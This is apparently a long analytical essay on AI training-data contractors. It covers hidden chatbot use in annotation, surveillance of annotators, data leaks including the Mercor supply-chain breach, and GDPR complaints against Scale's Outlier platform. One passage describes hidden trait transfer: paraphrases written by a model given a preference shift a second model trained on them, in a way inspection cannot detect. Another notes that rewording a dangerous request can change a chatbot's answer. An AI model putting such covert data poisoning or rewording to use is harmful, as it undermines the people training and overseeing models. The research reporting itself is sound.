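Labs already have models judge answers, and models can do it as well as crowds. For *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024), He, Huang and colleagues had 415 Mechanical Turk workers sort 3,177 passages from scientific papers into categories such as "method" and "finding". They collected 20 labels per passage on each of two versions of the task page and dropped workers who did badly. The best way of combining the workers' labels was 81.5% accurate, against 83.6% for GPT-4. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that people working with language models produced better preference data than people working alone, particularly on objective tasks. If a chatbot is better than the contractor, secretly using it might improve the dataset.

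This argument is good for questions with checkable answers, where the lab may have overpaid but the label is still right. It is weaker when the lab wants a second opinion. He and colleagues got their best result, 87.5%, by combining GPT-4's labels with the crowd's, because people were better at recognising findings and GPT-4 was better at everything else. If the workers had all secretly copied GPT-4, combining the labels would have left accuracy at 83.6%, and the researchers would have paid for thousands of labels they already had.

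Using several different chatbots wouldn't fully solve this problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and treated the majority view of 100 people as correct. The models' errors overlapped so much that the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped little.

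Human annotators did better, with between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. This may overstate the human advantage somewhat, because Kohli used a human majority to define the right answers. The models were also older than today's best. Still, contractors who consult chatbots probably lose some of this independence.

Written answers may also become more alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for 50 metaphors about time each and described two main clusters, one around a river and one around a weaver. Across 100 open-ended questions, 79% of the sets of 50 answers from a single model had an average similarity score above 0.8. The researchers also found that reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well on answers that people disagreed about, which are where a lab has the most to learn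 from real people.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this evidence doesn't show the models' answers are unusually similar. Answers to the same question tend to get high similarity scores even when their ideas differ, and nobody had measured how similar people's answers would be. The models also gave more varied answers when asked to. Still, 80.5% of the 750 time metaphors in the paper's own test used a river. If a lab asked 100 contractors for a metaphor about time and all of them pasted in a chatbot's first suggestion, about 80 of the metaphors would probably use a river. People might often choose a river too, but the lab would want to learn that from answers people wrote themselves.

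Secret chatbot use also leaves a false record of where the data came from. If a lab discovers that a certain chatbot overrates long answers, it can find, delete and replace the ratings it collected from that chatbot itself, but not the ones contractors submitted as their own.

A record of which model wrote a text may matter even when the text looks harmless. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told one model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase text on other subjects. Training a second model on the paraphrases raised its preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. Inspecting the content couldn't reveal the transfer. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that such effects come from LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added parameters. The effect also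 seems a minor risk in a mixed dataset, because contractors use various chatbots and few of those have been given an instruction like the one in the experiment.

### ChatGPT's answers in a project for Google

The origin of an answer can also matter legally, because OpenAI's terms forbid using ChatGPT's output to train rival models. In 2023, Scale's contractors generated thousands of ChatGPT responses and compared them with those of Bard, the Google chatbot that later became Gemini. Windows Central's *To catch up with ChatGPT, Google reportedly cribbed OpenAI's homework* reports this from documents that Business Insider obtained. Scale's managers thought ChatGPT's answers had better formatting and more interesting facts, and offered contractors a 15% bonus for responses better than ChatGPT's.

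Windows Central reports that the contractors used ChatGPT's responses to improve Bard's. Scale denied using ChatGPT's output to train any model, then or now. It said the documents described standard side-by-side evaluations, which people often mistake for training.

Both accounts could be partly true. Contractors who see that ChatGPT's answer has a clearer layout may use the same layout in their next answer for Bard. ChatGPT would then have influenced the work even though none of its text had entered the training data. The documents, as reported, don't show whether any text did.

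In this project, managers knew that contractors were using ChatGPT and could limit what they did with its answers. If a contractor on another project secretly pastes in ChatGPT's text, the client may unknowingly train a rival model on it. Neither the client's agreement with the platform nor the platform's assurances would keep that text out of the dataset.

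## Does being watched improve or worsen the work?

Platforms expect monitoring to deter cheating and keep contractors focused. Critics expect it to make contractors anxious and hurried, push them towards answers a reviewer will approve, and make them put effort into looking busy. Research on other jobs gives each side some support, but nobody seems to have published a trial of screen recording on people who produce AI training data.

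### How the labels would differ

Measures such as agreement among contractors can't settle whether surveillance improves their work. Suppose a model's memo about a mine relies on an outdated safety standard, and one engineer notices but most reviewers wouldn't. If she fears for her own score, she may give the memo the high rating that reviewers expect. Agreement among contractors then rises, but the laboratory loses the most useful rating in the batch. A test of surveillance therefore has to include questions on which the most common answer is wrong.

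| Measure | If the platforms are right | If the critics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on gold tasks | Rises | Stays flat or falls, especially on hard tasks |
| Agreement with reviewers | Rises | Also rises, because people play safe |
| Correct answers that most reviewers would miss | Become more common | Become rarer |
| Chatbot use | Falls | Continues, perhaps on a phone |
| Typing and mouse activity | Follows the work | Increases without better answers |
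| People who leave | Mostly cheats | Careful workers too |

### Average effects in other workplaces

Two papers pool the research on electronic monitoring at work, which ranges from measuring typing speed to video and GPS tracking. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) used 73 samples with 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) used 70 samples. Both report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

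| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Overall performance | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing | Not reported | 0.09 |

These effects are small. If a company monitored half its staff, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen monitored worker was more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring made no difference. A correlation of 0.19 would raise that to 61%. Neither performance result is distinguishable from zero. The two analyses probably share many studies, so they only partly confirm each other. The 2020 figures come from an early version of the work. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, the final version, came out in 2023.

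Platforms can cite a more favourable result from the 2020 analysis, a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and performance on people's main tasks alone, which is distinguishable from zero. The correlation was 0.20 when employers monitored for administrative or safety reasons, 0.08 when they did it to appraise or discipline people, and −0.05 when they gave no reason. The margins of error overlap, so the stated reason may not matter as much as these figures suggest. Stress was higher with monitoring in all three cases.

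Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring had a correlation of −0.01 with both the quality and quantity of work, so the averages don't show people sacrificing quality for speed, as critics predicted. But targets and feedback seem to make monitoring harder to bear. Monitoring had a correlation of −0.25 with job satisfaction where workers had performance targets, compared with −0.08 where they had none. Its correlation with stress was 0.27 where workers received feedback from the system and −0.02 where they didn't. Schleifer, Galinsky and Pan found that monitoring worsened mood and physical discomfort among data-entry workers who kept missing the required speed, especially those who missed it narrowly. Many AI contractors also work to target times.

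Half the studies that Siegel and colleagues used date from 2009 or earlier, and research in real workplaces has concentrated on call centres. The figure for counterproductive behaviour comes from 11 samples in which workers reported their own or their colleagues' behaviour. Some employers may also have started monitoring because workers were already breaking rules, which would produce the same correlation.

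### Checking the result

Studies of "monitoring" often combine two practices: checking what a worker produced, as platforms do with gold tasks and reviewers, and recording how the worker behaved while producing it. Evidence that checking results deters cheating is only weak evidence that recording screens does too.

The best evidence for deterrence comes from a field experiment that Nagin and colleagues ran with 768 employees of a US telemarketing company. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* summarises the experiment. Callers asked people to donate to a non-profit, and the company phoned some of the supposed donors back. When callers had reason to think these checks were rare, a significant share cheated more, but many others didn't change their behaviour. This supports the platforms' view that some people weigh the gain from cheating against the risk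 of getting caught. But the experiment is evidence for checking results, since the company didn't need to watch anyone type.

In *The Invisible Eye?*, Bhave found that call-centre workers also had better call quality when less time passed between assessments. This is a correlation, and may arise because good managers assess more often. A field experiment in Kenya gives firmer evidence. In *Conspicuous Monitoring and Remote Work*, Jensen, Lyons and colleagues (2020) made the monitors' activity more visible to remote workers without changing the pay or the monitoring technology, and the workers improved on parts of the task that they weren't directly paid for. A contractor who gets a fixed sum per ranking isn't directly paid for checking the map either, so a platform might get more careful work just by showing people that somebody reads what they submit.

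But control can also backfire, even among crowd workers. Herz and Zihlmann (2025), in *Adverse effects of control?*, introduced a control mechanism partway through a job on Mechanical Turk. Performance fell, mainly on difficult tasks, which are the kind AI laboratories increasingly pay for. It stayed about the same on easy tasks.

### Recording the worker

Thiel and colleagues argue that surveillance can encourage the behaviour it is supposed to prevent. In *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, a Harvard Business Review article about two studies, they report that monitored employees were substantially more likely to cheat on a test, steal equipment or work slowly on purpose. The academic version of the article is Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023), *Stripped of agency*. Mellor (2022), in *Monitoring your employees at work may actually make them slack off*, reports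 that in one study, people who had been told they were under surveillance cheated more on a series of tasks.

Thiel and colleagues attribute this to people feeling less responsible for policing themselves when they know somebody is watching. They found a weaker effect among people who felt their employer treated them fairly. An unexplained suspension could therefore make monitoring less effective on everyone who hears about it. But someone who cheats in a one-off study has little to lose, while an Outlier contractor can lose an account. The experiment is good evidence that surveillance can make people feel less responsible for their own conduct, but it doesn't show that this effect outweighs the fear of punishment.

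The trial closest to contract work on AI used 434 remote workers hired through the freelancing site Upwork. The design called for data entry, with a screenshot every ten minutes. Kala and Lyons (2025), in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, divided the workers into more and less productive halves, then randomly varied whether surveillance continued and whether managers cited the worker's performance to justify the decision. Surveillance had no significant effect on average, but leaving the decision unexplained reduced output.

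Clark reports in *Digital Monitoring is No Substitute for Engaged Management for Remote Work Success* that less productive workers who had to stay under surveillance without an explanation produced about 17% less than those who could opt out. Among the more productive workers, those released from surveillance without an explanation did 17% worse than those who stayed under it. The platforms' habit of not explaining their decisions may therefore reduce their output somewhat. But the study counted correct data-entry cells, and the result may not apply to work that is harder to measure, such as judging a legal argument.

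The effect of monitoring may also depend on how managers use the recordings. In *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust*, Thiel, McClean and colleagues (2024) found that performance fell and misbehaviour rose when supervisors used monitoring for control, which they contrast with using the data to help people improve. A platform that looks at recordings only when it wants to suspend someone is using them purely for control.

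The claim that people waste effort on looking active has weaker support. Sum, Shi and Fox (2024), in *It's Always a Losing Game*, analysed 200 Reddit posts and interviewed ten people, some of whom used technical tricks to get round monitoring. One poster described workers sacrificing quality and safety to improve their times. The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "spy", "micromanage" and "bossware", so they were likely to find complaints. Their study shows that some workers use such tricks, but it can't show how much working time the tricks take up. Contractors who pause their timers do something similar.

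Recording can also change who does the work. Gig workers tend to demand higher pay for monitored jobs, according to *The Hidden Costs and Benefits of Monitoring in the Gig Economy*. In *Gender Wage Gap in Online Gig Economy and Gender Differences*, Liang, Hong and colleagues found that women were less willing than men to apply for such jobs. An experiment on Mechanical Turk suggested that women would also give up more pay to avoid monitoring, and the researchers estimate that this difference could explain 44% of the gender pay gap they observed. If monitoring drove away more women than men, a laboratory studying what the public finds offensive would get a distorted answer, even if everyone who stayed worked carefully.

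### Could strain change what people prefer?

Stress might change which answers contractors prefer, as well as causing extra mistakes. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that strain could shift many people's preferences in the same direction. They expect strained raters to favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort and take longer to suggest what to do next.

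Their formal argument starts with *p*₀, the share of unstrained raters who prefer an answer. If a fraction *f* of the labels comes from strained raters, and strain raises their preference for that answer by δ, the recorded share is:

*p* = *p*₀ + *f*δ

Suppose unstrained raters are evenly split between two replies to a grieving user, one that comforts throughout and one that moves on to practical advice. If strained raters supply a fifth of the labels and choose the comforting reply 15 percentage points more often than the others, the comforting reply's recorded share is 50% + 0.2 × 15% = 53%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this raises the reward gap from zero to about 0.12. In the idealised training described earlier, with β at 10, a model that had written both kinds of reply equally often would then write the comforting kind 77% of the time.

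Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift. Shared conditions would also make the raters less independent, which would make the recorded share less certain without changing its average. In the paper's example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgments of people in the same group. This reduces the effective number of raters by a factor of 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

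The arithmetic is correct if its assumptions hold, but nobody has tested the main assumptions on preference raters. The values of *f*, δ and the correlation are illustrative. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderators and safety labellers who see violent or abusive material, and the paper mentions monitoring only briefly.

Its example, combined with the evidence on stress, suggests that monitoring alone would have a small effect. A correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress puts about nine more workers in every hundred above the median stress level. If each of them became 15 points more likely to choose the comforting reply, the recorded share would rise from 50% to 51.3%. That 1.3-point rise is much smaller than the seven-point shift in labels caused by a biased chatbot in the earlier example, though training could enlarge this rise too.

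Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose an audit that needs only a model's answers. It uses 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety questions, and collects at least five answers to each prompt. Software measures how soon an answer offers comfort, how strongly, and how much comfort it gives relative to practical advice. Their theory predicts unusual comfort in answers to the prompts about distress but not in answers to the neutral ones.

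A model could show this pattern because its developer wanted a comforting chatbot, so the audit can't establish that tired raters caused it. The planned pilot can't either, because it would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an open model for which GPT-4o, not people, rated the newly generated comparisons. The pilot would test whether the measurements are reliable, and the paper reports no results from it.

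A platform could test the theory more directly with its existing records. It could shuffle the prompts and check whether the same contractor chooses the comforting reply more often after several hours of distressing material than at the start. If the contractor's choices stayed stable once the platform accounted for topic and changes in the instructions, the theory would look much weaker.

### The missing experiment

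Comparing Outlier's projects that record screens with those that don't would be misleading, because the tasks differ and contractors can avoid the recorded ones. A fair test would give all contractors the same work and pay, check their output as usual for a week, and then also record the screens of a randomly chosen half. Both groups would keep the same gold tasks and reviewers, so any later difference between them would come from the recording.

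The test might need to be large. If contractors' accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, a study would need a little over 300 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. But suppose chatbots produced 10% of submissions and got 70% of the gold tasks right, against 88% for people. If recording stopped half of that chatbot use, average accuracy would rise by only 0.9 points. Detecting that would take nearly 1,600 people per group, which is still a tiny share of Outlier's 900,000 contractors.

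The researchers would have to measure chatbot use the same way in both groups. If they counted cases found in the recordings, the recorded group would look more dishonest simply because it was recorded. Instead, they could use supervised sessions, text classifiers and comparisons with chatbots' answers, and withhold the results from the staff who decide on suspensions. When measuring agreement between reviewers, they should include questions that most reviewers get wrong, to distinguish better judgment from choosing the answer others are expected to give.

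Drop-out can also make the comparison hard to interpret. Suppose 290 of 300 unrecorded contractors finish, with an average accuracy of 86%, while only 240 of 300 recorded contractors finish, with an average of 88%. Recording may have made people more careful or driven away the weaker workers. First-week accuracy scores would help show which happened. The platform should also report who left, since it might have lost careful people along with the cheats.

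Kala and Lyons's result is a good reason to split the recorded group and explain the recording to only half of it. Another group could work unrecorded with longer deadlines, paid for with the money saved on storing and reviewing screenshots. If that group's work improved more, the platform could get better data for the same money without seeing anyone's screen.

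## Do leaks come from contractors or from the companies?

Recording contractors' screens might protect clients' secrets, but it wouldn't have stopped most of the large leaks that journalists have documented since 2025. Platforms left files open to anyone with the link, and hackers got into Mercor's systems through software it used. People with legitimate access account for fewer of the known cases, though one of those leaks revealed that contractors read ChatGPT users' conversations.

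### What can leak, and how platforms try to stop it

Project instructions are probably the easiest thing to leak, because every contractor on a project needs them. They show what the client is trying to teach its model and how it defines a good answer. WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026) reports that AI labs worry rivals in the United States and China could use such material to learn how the labs train their models. A screenshot of a task can also show how an unreleased model behaves.

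Test questions lose their value when they leak. Suppose a lab has 200 private questions like the one about the mine's grid connection, and its model can answer 40% of them without having seen them before. If 30 of the questions and their answers end up in the training data, the model will get those 30 right and 40% of the rest, so its score will rise to 49% even though the model is no better at answering new questions.

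Other leaks mainly hurt people outside the lab. A ChatGPT conversation may describe the user's illness, and a platform's files may hold a contractor's passport, tax details and face scan. A contractor can't change their face after a leak the way a lab can rewrite its instructions.

Platforms rely partly on confidentiality agreements, and contractors who break one risk a lawsuit or the loss of their account. But someone working on a borrowed account hasn't signed one. Code names limit what a careless contractor can give away, since a stranger who sees a screenshot labelled "Chordus" can't tell from the name that the project belongs to Meta.

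Limiting access also helps, because even a trustworthy workforce will probably leak if it is large enough. If each contractor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of posting something confidential during a project, a project with 100 contractors has about a 1% chance of a leak. One with 10,000 contractors, like some of OpenAI's, has about a 63% chance.

Screen recording doesn't catch a contractor photographing the instructions with a phone, but a platform could trace some of those photographs by giving each contractor a slightly different version of the instructions. Writing 14 of the sentences in two ways each would allow 16,384 versions, enough for a project with 10,000 contractors. The platform could then identify the contractor from a photograph of the full page, without recording their computer.

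### Files open to anyone with the link

In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI had kept client files in 85 Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. TechRepublic reported that the clients were Meta, Google and xAI. Some of the files listed workers Scale suspected of cheating, so a stranger could have looked some of them up, even though Outlier, Scale's platform for contractors, often doesn't tell suspended contractors what they did wrong.

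Scale began to restrict access after that report, according to Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025). The links were probably left open for convenience, because a platform that constantly adds and removes contractors would otherwise have to keep updating the list of people who may open each file.

Surge AI made the same mistake at least twice. In July 2025, Inc. found an 83-page set of safety guidelines for people who train chatbots. Surge took it down when the magazine asked about it, and said it was several years old and purely for internal research. But the document was last updated on 16 July 2024, and its introduction gives advice to people who mark chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. It may have been used for research, but contractors could well have worked from it.

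The other file was a spreadsheet of websites that Surge's contractors should use or avoid while helping to train Anthropic's models. Surge kept it in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider pointed this out, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*. The list allowed Bloomberg and the New England Journal of Medicine but banned Reddit and The New York Times. Anthropic said that it hadn't known about the list and that Surge had made it without Anthropic's involvement, according to Business Insider's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*. Anthropic may therefore have learned something about its own training data from the leak.

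A contractor may have shown reporters where to find some of these files, but Scale and Surge could have blocked outside access by restricting each file to named accounts, which costs much less than recording thousands of screens. AI labs make similar mistakes with no contractors involved. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic had left details of an unreleased model in an unsecured data store.

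### The breach at Mercor

The attack that reached Mercor began with Trivy, a program that scans code for security flaws. The developers of LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to AI services, used Trivy to check their own code and believe the attackers got in through it, according to SecurityWeek's *Mercor Hit by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*.

A group called TeamPCP obtained a LiteLLM developer's login details and published two malicious versions of the library in late March 2026. The versions were available for only about 40 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). But companies that installed them ran code that sent passwords and cloud keys to the attackers. The malicious versions may have exposed credentials at more than 2,500 organisations, according to Ofonagoro's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed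 Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026).

Mercor was the first victim to acknowledge publicly that the campaign had affected it, according to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). It is less clear what the attackers took. Hackers using the name Lapsus$ claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by a law firm that is suing Mercor, gives this breakdown from public reports:

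| Data the hackers claim to have | Size | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Interview videos and identity documents | about 3,000 GB | 72% |
| Source code and internal systems data | 939 GB | 23% |
| Candidate records, including Social Security numbers | 211 GB | 5% |

If these figures are right, more than three quarters of the stolen data concerned the people Mercor had screened. But size is a poor guide to importance, since video files are large and a client's entire instructions might fit in a few megabytes.

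Mercor declined to say whether anyone had accessed or stolen contractors' or customers' data, according to TechInformed. The hackers published samples that appeared to include internal Slack data and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). The samples make the hackers' claim more credible but don't confirm how much they took. WIRED reports that researchers doubt the hackers are connected to the original Lapsus$, since several criminal groups have used the name.

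Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely after the breach. OpenAI kept its projects going while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data, and said the incident didn't affect its users' data. WIRED found it unclear whether the exposed material would help a competitor much. Contractors on Meta's projects hadn't caused the breach, but they couldn't log any hours during the pause, and a project lead on Chordus told them only that Mercor was "currently reassessing the project scope".

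Mercor seems to have recovered well from its breach. It lost Meta's business as a result, according to Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, but by July it was in talks with investors at twice its previous valuation. If investors care this little about a breach, lawsuits may have to provide much of the pressure on companies to protect contractors' data. The first class action, filed on 1 April, concerned more than 40,000 people, and Mercor faced at least seven by late April, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*.

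Outside attacks can also start with a company's own carelessness. In October 2026 an attacker compromised LiteLLM again, using a key that its developers had accidentally published in May. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the developers had removed the file containing the key but never cancelled the key itself. Users downloaded the malicious version about 49,000 times in the roughly two hours it was available.

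### Monitoring data can leak too

Plaintiffs represented by Hausfeld allege that the data stolen from Mercor included screenshots of contractors' personal computers taken by Insightful, the monitoring program. No court has tested this claim. If it is true, the thieves may have obtained another copy of clients' secrets, because a screenshot of someone at work usually shows the task along with any private messages. PYMNTS reports that plaintiffs also accuse Mercor of sharing monitoring data with clients, which would leave copies in more places where they could be stolen.

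Monitoring companies also pass data on in the ordinary course of business. In *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (May 2026), researchers at Northeastern University tested nine widely used monitoring products. They found that all nine sent information that identified workers, such as names and email addresses, to other companies in a single session. They counted 121 cases, 76 involving managers' data and 45 involving ordinary workers' data. The recipients included Facebook, Google and Microsoft.

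The products also sent details such as IP addresses and pages visited to 145 outside web domains. Individual products contacted between 14 and 54 of them. Three of the nine could track a worker's location even when the phone app was running in the background. Only two of the companies publicly named any of the outside firms that received workers' data, and their lists were incomplete. Hubstaff, one of the two, made the timer on Outlier and the program that xAI told its tutors to install.

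This kind of sharing isn't the same as a breach. Some recipients provide customer support or payment services that a monitoring company may need, and the test couldn't show what they did with the data. The published findings include no report of a product sending out screenshots or keystrokes. But they show that a contractor who agrees to monitoring by one company may be giving information to dozens of others. A platform that wants to limit leaks therefore has to check its monitoring supplier as well as its contractors.

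Deleting recordings quickly reduces the risk considerably. Outlier normally deletes screenshots after seven days, so a thief would find about 2% of what they would find on a platform that kept everything for a year. Scale can keep facial data for up to two years, which leaves much more to steal.

### Managers and others with access

Managers usually have access to far more confidential information than any contractor. In September 2025 Scale sued Mercor and Eugene Ling, Scale's former head of engagement management. Scale alleged that Ling had downloaded more than 100 customer strategy documents and other confidential files to a personal Google Drive while in contact with Mercor, according to Claims Journal (2025). Many of the documents concerned one large customer, and Scale alleged that Ling had contacted that customer on Mercor's behalf before he left Scale.

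Mercor's co-founder Surya Midha said that Ling had told the company about old documents in his Drive, but that Mercor had never accessed them. Mercor had offered to have Ling destroy the files, which would also have destroyed evidence. Scale alleged that Ling had shared the documents with Mercor, his new employer, according to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025).

Scale's suit against Mercor doesn't seem to have a publicly reported outcome. Law360's *Scale AI, Inc. v. Mercor.io Corporation et al* (2025) lists only an article about the original filing. A similar case suggests how hard it can be to hold a rival responsible. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI for the second time, ruling that asking new employees about their past work doesn't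 amount to encouraging them to steal secrets. Scale's claim is more specific, since it names particular files and a customer, but Scale would still have to show what Mercor did.

An alert when an employee downloads an unusual number of documents might have stopped a manager from copying files, which recording contractors' screens couldn't have done. Such an alert would only require recording activity on the company's own systems.

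In April 2026 a small group gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking abilities. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group used details from the Mercor breach and the credentials of a member who worked for an outside firm that evaluates Anthropic's models. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity spread beyond that firm's systems. Closer supervision of the member might have helped, which partly supports the platforms' position. The case also shows that a breach at one supplier can make another supplier's access more dangerous.

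### When a leak serves the public

For his report on Project Lily, Cox saw instruction guides, Slack channels and real prompts from ChatGPT users. OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read conversations, summarise what the user wanted, and rate and criticise a set of possible replies. One aim was to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. The contractors couldn't see usernames, but some tasks came with a summary of the user's earlier chats, which could include where the person lived.

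OpenAI said it runs conversations through a filter that removes personal information before reviewers see them, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote private. A person who worked with the prompts told Cox they didn't think users would imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

This is a good argument for the leak, because people can't decide sensibly what to tell a chatbot if they don't know who may read it. But showing real prompts to a journalist exposed users' private conversations to another stranger. Cox limited the harm by not quoting any prompts, although he said he did this to protect his sources. The instruction guides alone could have shown much of how the project worked without exposing anyone's chats.

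The recording that might catch a contractor selling secrets could also catch one talking to the press. Cox asks other reviewers to contact him from a device they don't use for work. That is easy for someone with a spare phone, but many contractors work on their own computers and may not know exactly what a platform's software records.

US law gives such people limited protection. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. It doesn't protect someone who tells a journalist in the same way, and it helps little if the practice they disclose is legal but the public would object to it.

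Surge's leaked guidelines for contractors are a harder case. Under them, a chatbot should refuse to answer "how do I break into an office building?" but could give a general answer to "how do people break into office buildings?" Publishing this might help somebody reword a dangerous request, but they would get only a high-level explanation, and the public has an interest in knowing the rules that shape chatbots' answers. A lab could remove some of the reason for leaks by publishing its general rules while keeping test questions and users' conversations secret.

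### The leaks that never happened

The known cases don't show how often contractors would leak without monitoring. If monitoring prevents nine leaks out of ten, the public sees only the tenth and may conclude that contractors are careful. Small leaks, such as a contractor showing a friend a screenshot, also rarely make the news, whereas a reporter can open an unprotected Google Doc and check what it contains. Journalists also protect their sources by concealing how they got documents, so some leaks by contractors may look like leaks by employees.

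Platforms could therefore be right that monitoring prevents many leaks. The cases support a narrower criticism that monitoring contractors does nothing about unprotected files, stolen passwords or managers with too much access, which caused most of the large publicly known exposures.

It would be hard to measure in an experiment how many leaks monitoring prevents, because contractors probably leak rarely. Suppose again that 1 contractor in 10,000 leaks something during a project, and that recording halves this rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a platform would need about 460,000 recorded contractors and as many unrecorded ones, slightly more people in total than Outlier's entire workforce. It would be more practical for platforms to publish how many leaks they have traced, whether each came from a contractor, an employee or an outside attack, and what evidence identified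 the source.

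## Is the monitoring lawful?

Scale AI may have a good legal reason to check Outlier's European contractors for fraud, but it could still lose much of noyb's case against it, which no regulator has ruled on yet. Preventing fraud doesn't justify letting LinkedIn know that someone has opened a task page, or Scale's alleged failure to answer workers' requests for their own data. It better justifies face scans and screen recording, but European law attaches conditions to both that Scale may not have met.

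### What noyb alleges

On 27 October 2026 noyb sent five complaints to national privacy regulators, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. According to Rijo, each concerns one Outlier worker, whom noyb represents under Article 80(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The complaints share three grievances, and different rules govern each.

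| Grievance | Main rules |
|---|---|
| Trackers on workers' devices | A website needs consent to store or read data on a device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user requested (ePrivacy Directive, Article 5(3)). Using personal data also requires a legal basis (GDPR, Article 6). |
| Repeated face checks through Persona | A company may not use facial measurements to identify someone unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent (GDPR, Article 9). |
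| Unanswered requests for data | A company must give people a copy of their personal data, normally within a month (GDPR, Articles 12 and 15). |

A company with a main office in the EU usually deals with one lead regulator, in the country where that office is. Scale AI has no such office, so each worker complained in the country where they live and work. Its 2024 policy for Outlier names a representative in Dublin, but a representative doesn't count as a main office. The workers therefore don't have to wait for a lead regulator, but the four authorities could reach different conclusions about the same trackers.

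noyb wants the regulators to investigate and consider fines, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). It also wants them to examine how Outlier assigns tasks, Bot Mutiny reports. The maximum fine for the most serious GDPR violations is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Scale denies the allegations and maintains that contributors consent to its practices.

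### Trackers that don't catch cheats

Under the ePrivacy Directive, Scale needs a worker's consent to use a tracker unless the tracker is strictly necessary for the service the worker requested. A contractor can rank two answers without any data going to Facebook. The complaint about advertising trackers therefore doesn't depend on whether Scale has a good reason to monitor contractors. Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb, asks in Rijo's report, "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?"

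Scale could still win this point if workers had freely accepted the trackers through a cookie banner. Regulators would need to check what the banner offered, whether refusing stopped the trackers, and whether any tracker started before the worker clicked. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent, so a worker who just continued to the task page has probably not agreed.

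Session replay is a closer case. The French complaint alleges that Fullstory, a session-replay tool, logged cursor movements and keyboard input. Scale could argue that checking how an answer was entered is necessary to the service, because workers come to Outlier for paid work and clients won't pay for unchecked work. But regulators have generally read the exception narrowly. The argument would be particularly weak if Scale's fraud investigators never opened the recordings and only its web designers used them.

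### Is the recording necessary?

Scale AI publicly emphasizes consent, but the September 2025 version of its privacy policy for contributors lists 14 purposes for using personal information and doesn't give consent as the legal basis for any of them. It gives the company's "legitimate interest" as the basis for preventing fraud, verifying identity and monitoring screens. Scale can ask contributors to accept its terms without relying on consent as the GDPR defines it, but then their acceptance doesn't settle whether the monitoring is legal.

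A company that relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis must meet three conditions: it must have a legitimate interest, the data processing must be necessary for that interest, and the rights of the people affected must not outweigh it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, sets out these conditions in guidance on web scraping (EDPB (2026)). According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024), which the board adopted as a draft for consultation, this legal basis is neither a last resort nor one to choose automatically.

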